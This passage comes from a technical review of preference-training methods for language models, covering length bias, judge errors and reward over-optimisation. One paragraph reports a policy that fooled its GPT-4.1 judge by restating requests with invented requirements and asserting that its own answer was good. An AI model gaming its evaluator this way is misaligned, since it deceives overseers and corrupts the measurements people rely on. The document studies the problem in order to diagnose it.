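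The number 16 makes the reward correct on average for an answer of median quality. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ log 16 = −log 2, the logarithm of its rank of 0.5.

On conversational prompts with Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL distance than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. These comparisons use the reward model's scores, so they show better optimisation but not necessarily better answers. The cause is also unclear, because the backward part of BOND can lower an answer's probability. Its success could come from the direction of the divergence, from this negative gradient, or from both.

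Backward KL has a drawback, too. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained models to write proofs in Lean with losses ranging from forward to backward KL. Their target distribution kept the base model's correct proofs in their original proportions and removed the wrong ones. Losses near backward KL gave the highest chance of a correct proof in one attempt, but losses near forward KL gave the highest chance of at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, because they preserved more varied approaches. AlpacaFarm's win rate counts one answer per prompt, so it would not have detected the variety that imitation preserves.

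### Lowering bad answers and sampling fresh ones

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested two other possible causes in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They classified methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they have a negative gradient. FeedME has neither property and PPO has both.

The first experiments used tasks in which only the length of an answer mattered, so the true reward was known. One version rewarded the shortest possible answer, which the starting model seldom wrote, and another rewarded an answer of average length, which it wrote often. A third again rewarded short answers, but most of its preference data was artificially shortened text unlike the model's own.

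When short answers were best, fresher samples helped PPO, and DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which is essentially Binary FeedME. DPO with fresh samples did best, so combining negative gradients with fresh samples helped more than using either alone. When average answers were best, all the methods performed about equally well. Negative gradients and fresh samples therefore seem to matter mainly when good answers are rare under the starting model.

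This condition may help explain why imitation does better on some tasks than others. If a model already solves a problem fairly often, copying its correct solutions can be enough. Tajwar and colleagues argue that human preferences are usually a harder case, because people tend to prefer answers longer than those the starting model writes. But even on Chaudhry's counting puzzle, which had an exact checker, repeated rounds of imitation recovered only about 30% of GRPO's lead.

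The cleanest evidence that the negative gradient helps comes from an artificial problem with ten-token answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on best-of-n answers and added a term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones. With the same data, this greatly improved the result and closed the gap to IPO, a variant of DPO.

They then tested real instructions, using AlpacaFarm's prompts and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. DPO raised the reward more than fine-tuning on preferred answers did. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. Staler samples also lowered the reward on AlpacaFarm, both for REINFORCE and for a method that trains the model to imitate its own answers in proportion to their reward.

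Fine-tuning on the preferred answers also raised the probability of the rejected ones. Two answers from one model to the same prompt have much in common, and imitating one makes whatever they share more likely. This is a good explanation for why FeedME gained nothing, but it does not by itself account for a fall below SFT.

DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers, but in the small Pythia model it lowered the probability of both. That probability must have gone to answers outside the pairs, which could be better or worse. In the Mistral experiment, where the paired answers came from different models and differed more, DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A negative gradient reliably makes bad answers less likely, but the training pairs don't fully determine which answers become more likely instead.

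Tajwar and colleagues also tested how often a method can reuse its samples. Two updates on each batch helped repeated best-of-n fine-tuning, but more could hurt it, because each extra update pulls the policy back towards the older policy that generated the answers. Eight updates did not hurt PPO, probably because of its ratio and clipping.

Their theory links both ingredients to the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable parameter, p is the answer's current probability and q its target. Apart from a constant shared by all answers, one small training step of size η changes log p by

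forward KL: η · (q − p)

backward KL: η · p · [log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)]

If two answers each have a current probability of 0.2 and their targets are 0.4 and 0.01, forward KL moves them apart by 0.39η and backward KL by 0.74η. Backward KL therefore separates good answers from bad ones faster, provided the policy already gives both fairly often. If both have a probability of 0.001, with the same targets, forward KL still separates them by 0.39η, but backward KL does so by only 0.004η. A policy learns very slowly from answers it hardly ever samples, and it learns those far more quickly by imitating good examples. This is one reason to do SFT before reinforcement learning.

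All of these experiments measure quality with a known formula or a reward model, not with human ratings. The group also did not vary the reward model's quality, so its results can't show how much a poor one would weaken the benefit of fresh samples.

### Training only on right answers, or only on wrong ones

In experiments on mathematics, researchers can isolate the negative gradient more directly by running GRPO and deleting part of each update, rather than comparing RAFT with a different algorithm.

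Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, did this with two models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They sampled answers and computed GRPO's advantages as usual, then removed either the wrong answers or the right ones before updating the policy. The training set had about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table lists accuracy on two US competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and average accuracy on four tests unlike the training problems.

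| Model and training | AIME (%) | AMC (%) | Other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 28.8 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| 1.5B, right and wrong answers | 36.4 | 71.1 | 44.9 |
| 1.5B, right answers only | 34.0 | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B, wrong answers only | 35.0 | 68.8 | 46.1 |
| 7B, before training | 55.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| 7B, right and wrong answers | 54.4 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| 7B, right answers only | 49.2 | 80.0 | 61.3 |
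| 7B, wrong answers only | 54.9 | 85.1 | 64.7 |

The small model kept most of its improvement whether training left out the right answers or the wrong ones. The larger model, trained only on right answers, fell 6 points below its starting level on AIME. Training only on wrong answers did about as well as the full method.

The length limit may have contributed to the larger model's fall. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens during training, so every correct answer was fairly short, but models could write 32,768 tokens at test time. Applying the shorter limit at test time lowered the original model's AIME score by 16 points but lowered the score of the model trained on correct answers by only 1.3, which suggests that the trained model had learned to stop early. Stopping early can reduce accuracy on hard problems.

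Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a less favourable conclusion about wrong answers. On three models, they compared training on only right or only wrong answers with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses both. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, either kind of answer alone raised the reward, but both together raised it more. With the 7-billion-parameter model that Mu and colleagues had used, either kind alone made reasoning worse. Qwen3 8B Base began to guess without reasoning when trained only on right answers, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones.

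The two studies disagree about whether training on wrong answers alone is enough, and they differ in algorithm and other settings. Both support using right and wrong answers together as the safer choice. Tang and colleagues also saw the loss of variety that others have reported. The policy repeated patterns that had worked when it learned from right answers, and kept trying new ones when it learned from wrong answers. In one set of runs, the best results came from giving right answers half their usual weight relative to wrong ones.

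Other results suggest that the negative gradient matters less. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which has no negative gradient, came close to GRPO. They also proposed Reinforce-Rej, which discards a problem if the sampled answers are all wrong or all right. It moved less far from the starting model relative to its gains and trained more stably. They advise being selective about which wrong answers to train against, rather than lowering the probability of every one.

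Most wrong answers to a mathematics problem are clearly wrong, but the rejected answer to an open-ended request may be nearly as good as the preferred one. These ablations therefore can't show how strongly a model should learn from rejected answers when the preference labels are noisy.

### Errors in the scores

RAFT learns only from the top-scoring answer sampled for each prompt, while RLOO learns from all the sampled answers and so depends less on any one score. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether this makes RLOO more robust. They gave both methods the same number of samples per prompt, the same reward model and the same starting policy, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts.

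| Task and model | Samples per prompt | RLOO win rate (%) | RAFT win rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 2 | 74.2 | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 4 | 77.9 | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 2 | 47.6 | 37.7 | 9.9 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 4 | 43.7 | 42.1 | 1.6 |
| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 2 | 62.2 | 58.4 | 3.8 |
| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 4 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 0.8 |

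RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, but only the gaps of 4.7 and 9.9 points exceed twice the standard error of about 2 points. Going from two samples to four raised RAFT's average win rate by 3.4 points and RLOO's by 0.6. We would expect this if weak selection limits RAFT, because the best of four answers is a considerably better example than the best of two, whereas RLOO already learns from both answers when there are only two.

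Ahmadian and colleagues then added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. Both RAFT and RLOO ended with lower true reward, but RAFT's fell much more at the two higher noise levels. Ahmadian and colleagues report these falls as training curves, without numbers.

A simple case shows why the methods differ. Suppose one of two answers truly scores 1 point higher than the other. RAFT trains on whichever has the higher noisy score. It picks the better answer 76% of the time with noise of 1, 59% with noise of 3 and 56% with noise of 5, so its average push towards that answer shrinks to 52%, 19% and 11% of full strength. RLOO's weights are proportional to the score gap, and random errors in that gap cancel out over many samples. Its average push therefore stays at full strength, although individual updates vary more.

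A real reward model may overrate long or confident answers every time. Unlike the errors in this experiment, such errors do not cancel out, and RLOO would optimize for them as steadily as for the true reward. The experiment shows that RLOO is more robust to inconsistent scores, but not that it is more robust to bad reward models in general.

The group also varied the KL penalty on the dialogue task, using two samples per prompt. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), both methods ended equally far from the SFT model, and RLOO had the higher reward. With β between 0.25 and 1, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and also moved further from the SFT model. A strong penalty can change which answer RAFT ranks first, but RAFT can only make that answer more likely. The penalty is more effective in RLOO because RLOO can also make an answer less likely if it has drifted too far.

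### Which explanations fit AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm wasn't designed to separate these causes, but some pairs of its methods differ in only a few respects.

| Comparison | Main difference | Simulated win rates (%) | Human win rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling and expert iteration | Whether a model has to copy the selection | 45.0 and 41.9 | 50.7 and 45.7 |
| DPO and FeedME | Whether training lowers the rejected answer | 46.8 and 36.6 | – |
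| PPO and Quark | Whether training lowers low-scoring answers | 46.8 and 35.6 | – |
| PPO and DPO | Fresh samples and a separate reward model | 46.8 and 46.8 | – |
| Expert iteration and FeedME | Best of 16 by a reward model, or best of 2 by a judge | 41.9 and 36.6 | 45.7 and 37.9 |

The best-supported explanations are that the model imitates the best answers imperfectly and that its training lacks a negative gradient, which would make bad answers less likely. Best-of-n sampling and expert iteration use the same reward model, so errors in its scores can't explain the gap between them. DPO and FeedME learn from the same 10,000 pairs, so the data can't explain their ten-point gap, which is also too large to be noise. Quark is weaker evidence because its design was changed and it was tuned less.

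Weak selection could explain the gap between expert iteration and FeedME, but those two methods also differ in their prompts and in who chose the answers. Weak selection can't be the main problem for FeedME's data, because DPO gained ten points from the same choices between two answers. The gain depends mainly on how much a method learns from each choice.

AlpacaFarm's results do not support stale samples as the explanation for the small gains, since DPO matched PPO without drawing new samples during training. Later experiments with online DPO show that fresh samples matter a great deal in longer training, which AlpacaFarm's short runs could not reveal. AlpacaFarm also did not test sensitivity to random noise, because the researchers never trained the full set of methods without the random label flips.

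AlpacaFarm's comparisons cannot separate the effect of the negative gradient from that of the direction of the KL divergence, because PPO and DPO differ from the imitation methods in both. To help separate them on the same instructions, one could fine-tune on the best of 16 answers while also lowering the probability of the worst, or run several rounds of expert iteration with many more prompts.

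## How much of the gain is real: answer length, judges and over-optimisation

A higher win rate does not always mean better answers. Judges may favour a feature other than quality, such as length, and a policy trained on their choices will learn to produce more of it. The reward model also makes its own mistakes, and methods that optimise its score harder exploit more of these mistakes.

### Longer answers in AlpacaFarm

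AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and its simulated judges did so 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, the crowdworkers chose it 69% of the time and the simulated judges 63%. The next table shows average answer length alongside the human win rates.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 278 | 44.3 |
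| FeedME | 371 | 37.9 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 383 | 40.7 |
| Expert iteration, n = 16 | 458 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 51 |
| PPO, length at 40 steps | 683 | 55.1 |
| ChatGPT, told to be brief | 333 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4, told to be brief | 504 | 69.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 950 | 6.5 |

Expert iteration, best-of-16 and PPO all produced longer answers than the SFT model and had higher win rates. Ranking the three by answer length gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. FeedME also produced longer answers than the SFT model, but its win rate was lower.

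A preference for length could in principle explain PPO's whole gain. Crowdworkers would choose PPO's answer over the SFT model's in an estimated 61% of comparisons. If PPO's answer were always longer, judges who picked the longer answer 62% of the time regardless of content would give almost the same result.

But the 62% is only a correlation, since longer answers often contain more information. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family. The PPO model explained each of its five causes in a sentence, which many readers would find more useful. The table also shows that a longer answer is not enough to win. LLaMA 7B wrote the longest answers and lost nearly every comparison, while the difference between ChatGPT and PPO was within the noise even though ChatGPT's answers were half as long.

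More text also leaves more room for error. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied that the German people did. PPO trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. PPO trained on simulated labels invented a Roman name for the city, "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues said it was unclear whether their methods had improved faithfulness or knowledge. Janiak and colleagues later found that SFT, PPO and DPO were about equally accurate on familiar instructions, which supports that doubt. Dubois and colleagues had told crowdworkers to consider accuracy, but estimated that a comparison would usually take no more than a minute, which is too short to check a paragraph of history.

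### PPO with length as the only reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) tested how much of PPO's gain comes from length. They trained Llama 7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical questions, labelled by votes on a public forum) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). They started from AlpacaFarm's SFT model for WebGPT and RLCD, and used AlpacaFarm's simulated judges for all three.

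They first sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each group. An improvement within a group can't come from length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length, set at 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A further check was to draw eight answers from the SFT model and return the longest.

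| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Each win rate comes from 500 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the length formula did as well as the reward model on all three datasets. A gain over SFT is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

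However, the judges responded to more than length. Picking the longest of eight answers helped only on Stack. On WebGPT, PPO with the length formula won more often than this method despite writing shorter answers (118 tokens against 141), so it must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this. Repetition and padding would move the policy far from the SFT model, so the penalty may favour lengthening answers with relevant detail. When they removed the penalty, the win rates with the length formula fell to 53%, 58% and 51%.

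They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs. The large score differences were mainly in a few easy pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one.

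Changing PPO, with a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length, shortened the answers in most cases but never improved on ordinary PPO's win rate. Changing the data worked better on one dataset, Stack, where Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. The same change gave worse results than ordinary PPO on RLCD and left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance.

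The study is directly relevant to AlpacaFarm's comparison of PPO with SFT, but not to the ranking of the other methods, because it did not test expert iteration or FeedME.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Some of AlpacaFarm's researchers later built a length correction into AlpacaEval. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference model's. For each model they fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

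P(model preferred) = σ( a + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + c · γₓ )

Here a is the general difference in quality between the two models, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and γₓ measures how difficult prompt x is for the reference model. The coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the corrected win rate.

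Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, φ is 0.6, and the model's answer to some prompt is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The judge will prefer the model's answer 61% of the time, and the corrected figure is 50%. The regression estimates φ by comparing prompts on which the model wrote much more than the reference with prompts on which it did not. If the model's answers were longer by the same amount on every prompt, the regression could not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

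The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When GPT-4 was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

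Many models changed places, as this selection from the March 2024 leaderboard shows.

| System | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel Mistral, DPO with best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual Mistral, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Samba-CoE v0.2 with best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Samba-CoE v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8 | 27.6 | −1 |
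| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |

KTO is another preference-training method. The largest falls were among open models that had been through preference training. This fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimised for a judge biased towards long answers.

These systems differ in much more than their training method, so the changes are not grounds for re-ranking the methods. The two Samba entries come closest to a controlled comparison. Best-of-16 added 5.2 points to the raw win rate and 3.9 to the length-corrected one, so three-quarters of its gain remained after correction. Online DPO's large lead over offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments was also measured with length controlled.

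Neither AlpacaFarm nor the AlpacaEval study gives length-corrected win rates for AlpacaFarm's seven methods, so we don't know whether the correction would change their order. FeedME would probably fall further below SFT, since it lost despite writing longer answers. PPO's lead over best-of-n sampling is the most doubtful, because PPO's answers were 21% longer and the 4.4-point gap was already within the noise.

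Correcting for length can also remove some of the real improvement along with the bias if training improves a model by making it explain more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an argument that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. This argument led to AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each answer with a reference of similar length instead of adjusting the result afterwards.

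*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes ConCISE, which measures padding directly. It shortens an answer in several ways and uses a language model to check whether the meaning is preserved. If half the words can be removed without losing content, the answer was padded.

### Newer judges and their errors

Answer length may influence recent model judges less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them, about a tenth of the effects reported in studies from 2023. The paper warns against generalising from this result, because it used only one set of instructions for the judges and one way of measuring length.

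*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a larger bias with a test that separates padding from completeness. Judges compared an answer with a padded version of itself, and a complete answer with a shortened one. A judge that chooses only on quality should prefer the complete answer but not the padded one. Three of the five judges favoured padding, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly penalised padding, at −0.12, and still chose the complete answer 96% of the time. Length bias therefore depends on the judge and the test, so a win rate from one judge needs checking with another.

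Model judges have other biases too. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first and answers from the same model as the judge. AlpacaFarm randomised the order of answers to counter the first bias. The second matters less for comparing its methods, because they all started from the same SFT model. In AlpacaEval, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order.

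Consistent errors do more damage once a policy trains against the judge, because the optimiser can exploit an error that always points in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software package that a model judge scored 4 out of 5 for robustness and a human expert scored 1 out of 5.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows policies over-optimising against a judge. Policies trained with the small model Qwen3-4B as judge soon scored highly with it but improved little when judged by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Another policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2 by misleading the judge, GPT-4.1. Its outputs restated the user's request with extra requirements that only its own answer met, and repeatedly asserted that the answer was good. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own, a problem that controlling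 for length would not catch.

### Why hard selection finds the errors

Over-optimisation has the same cause whether the score comes from a judge or a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) relate it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish several ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

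The first is ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, both following bell curves. Among answers with a given score, the average true quality lies above the overall mean by only a fraction of the score's excess:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a real gain in quality. The best-scoring of 16 answers is then 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average in score, but only 1.25 above average in quality. For 1,024 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. This noise makes the score overstate the improvement, but quality still rises when choosing from more answers, so noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

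The fall occurs only if the reward model's errors are larger for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to score longer answers higher, even when they are longer than any in its training data and the extra length no longer improves them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports another reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

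Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a needless apology and the reward model ranks those answers above all others. Best-of-4 sampling will return such an answer 4% of the time, best-of-16 15% of the time, best-of-128 72% of the time and best-of-1,024 almost always. The benefit of choosing among the normal answers grows much more slowly, so beyond some n the harm from the apologies outweighs it. PPO can also make the apologies common, because each time the model samples one and it scores highly, the update makes apologies more likely.

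### The fitted curves

Measuring the rise and fall with human judges would take many labels. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold reward.

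They measured the distance a policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The number α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

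Suppose the best-of-n curve peaks at n = 16, about the best value in AlpacaFarm. Best-of-4 then achieves 83% of the maximum gain, best-of-128 80% and best-of-1,024 only 36%. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a moderate error in choosing n loses little of the gain, but a very large n loses most of it and wastes compute.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality began to fall only after more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

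For the same gain, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model in KL divergence than best-of-n did, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, reinforcement learning had lower gold reward at first but reached a higher peak. This agrees with PPO's narrow lead over best-of-n sampling in AlpacaFarm.

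The KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. The gold reward model is also a substitute for people, so using it can't reveal errors that arise when human labels fail to reflect what people want.

### Label noise changed the ranking

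AlpacaFarm included a test of over-optimisation with real human labels. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from the simulated judges with their random label flips, or from a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same label for the same comparison. They then increased the number of PPO steps and n in best-of-n sampling.

With the crowdworkers' labels and the noisy simulated ones, win rates for PPO and best-of-n sampling rose and then fell. The best settings were about n = 16 and 40 to 80 PPO steps. Expert iteration levelled off, perhaps because fine-tuning never raised the score far enough to do harm. With clean GPT-4 labels, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels. A researcher using only the clean labels would have recommended the wrong method for training on the crowdworkers'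 judgements.

A further experiment with best-of-n sampling tested the flipped labels and the variety of judges separately. Win rates did not decline with the 13 judges and no flips, but they did seem to decline with the single GPT-4 prompt and flips. The group also tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which win rates declined. The simulator's agreement with human data on this decline is therefore partly a result of that choice.

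Flipped labels weaken the signal that the reward model learns from. If judges prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers that rate to 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that the reward model should learn shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. The reward model's errors do not shrink in proportion, so they more often determine which answer scores higher.

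Label noise can't be the only cause of the decline, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even with noise-free labels. Their reward models were smaller than AlpacaFarm's, which had 7 billion parameters, and most of their tests applied more optimisation. AlpacaFarm's clean-label test also used the same GPT-4 prompt to train the reward model and to judge the results. Any bias the reward model learned from that prompt would therefore have counted as quality. Clean labels probably only delay the decline.

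Increasing answer length does not explain the decline with human labels. PPO's average length fell from 683 characters at 40 steps to 624 at 80 and 496 at 200, while best-of-128 answers averaged 680 characters and did no better than best-of-16. The policies must also have been exploiting something other than length in the reward model.

Whether PPO or best-of-n sampling performs better thus depends on how reliable the labels are. With more reliable labels than AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers gave, a developer could select from many more answers per request and best-of-n might overtake PPO, but generating those answers would take more computation.

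### Delaying the decline

According to Lambert, an over-optimised run usually looks healthy, with reward still climbing, while results on other tests peak and then decline. An outside measure, such as a win rate from judges not used in training, can show when to stop.

Methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of these methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance can begin to decline before such methods have finished one pass through the data.

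More comparisons let a method optimise harder, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to the current prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant. Even a perfect reading of the data could do no more than find the best of those, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

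With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the limit from the data equals the limit from the KL divergence at about K = 3, which corresponds to best-of-56. Increasing K further cannot raise the bound, but ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about a third.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain reached, against 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so it is less certain exactly how the gain grows with M than that it grows slowly. The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. They did not train any policies, so the results may not carry over fully to PPO.

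Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on the unusual answers the policy has started to give. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if α and β stay the same, splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model for each adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The 2026 survey reports the same diminishing returns in later work on repeated feedback.

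Aouad and colleagues mention two other remedies. Pessimistic scoring marks down answers whose reward scores are uncertain. Ensembles combine several reward models, so a bad answer scores well only if most of them overrate it. Neither method removes an error that all the reward models have learned from the same data, such as a preference for longer answers.

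## What developers of released models report using

Many developers publish reports that show which training methods they chose for large models with real users, but they seldom train the same model with another method to compare the results. The most informative reports include test results from after each stage of training.

### OpenAI's move from FeedME to PPO

The InstructGPT paper describes PPO, but OpenAI did not use it for all of the first instruction-following models it offered to customers. OpenAI's model index listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, a form of fine-tuning on top-rated answers. Dubois and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 was the only model in the series trained with PPO. Some people questioned whether reinforcement learning mattered much, because text-davinci-002 already worked very well.

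The data company Scale, which supplied human feedback for Davinci003, compared it with Davinci002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* Davinci003 was better at rhyme and metre, and much more accurate at classifying 250 Yelp reviews without worked examples. With four examples in the prompt, Davinci003 scored 87.2% and Davinci002 91.6%, a difference within the noise. Davinci003 also wrote about 65% more text when summarising 60 articles. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for Davinci002. PPO made answers longer in AlpacaFarm too. But OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the two models may differ in more than the training algorithm.

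### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, trained with more than a million human comparisons that Meta collected in weekly batches. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only expert iteration, which it calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it also ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model for 200 to 400 steps. At about 330 seconds a step, the PPO run for the 70-billion-parameter model took between 18 and 37 hours.

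The third version, which had never been through PPO, beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety. These comparisons were scored by Meta's own reward models, which may be biased towards a model trained on answers they selected. When human raters later compared the final 70B model with ChatGPT, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Repeated expert iteration with fresh labels therefore seems to have achieved more than the single round in AlpacaFarm. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to repetition, because each version also had new comparisons and a better reward model.

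When Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a recipe without PPO. Meta repeated it six times:

1. People compare answers from the latest models and sometimes edit the better one.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
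3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on the selected answers and on other, mostly synthetic, data.
5. DPO trains the result further, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Llama 3 learned both by imitation and from a negative gradient. Meta also combined the two within the DPO loss by adding the SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2. One purpose was to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling, which Tajwar and colleagues had seen happen when a small model was trained with DPO.

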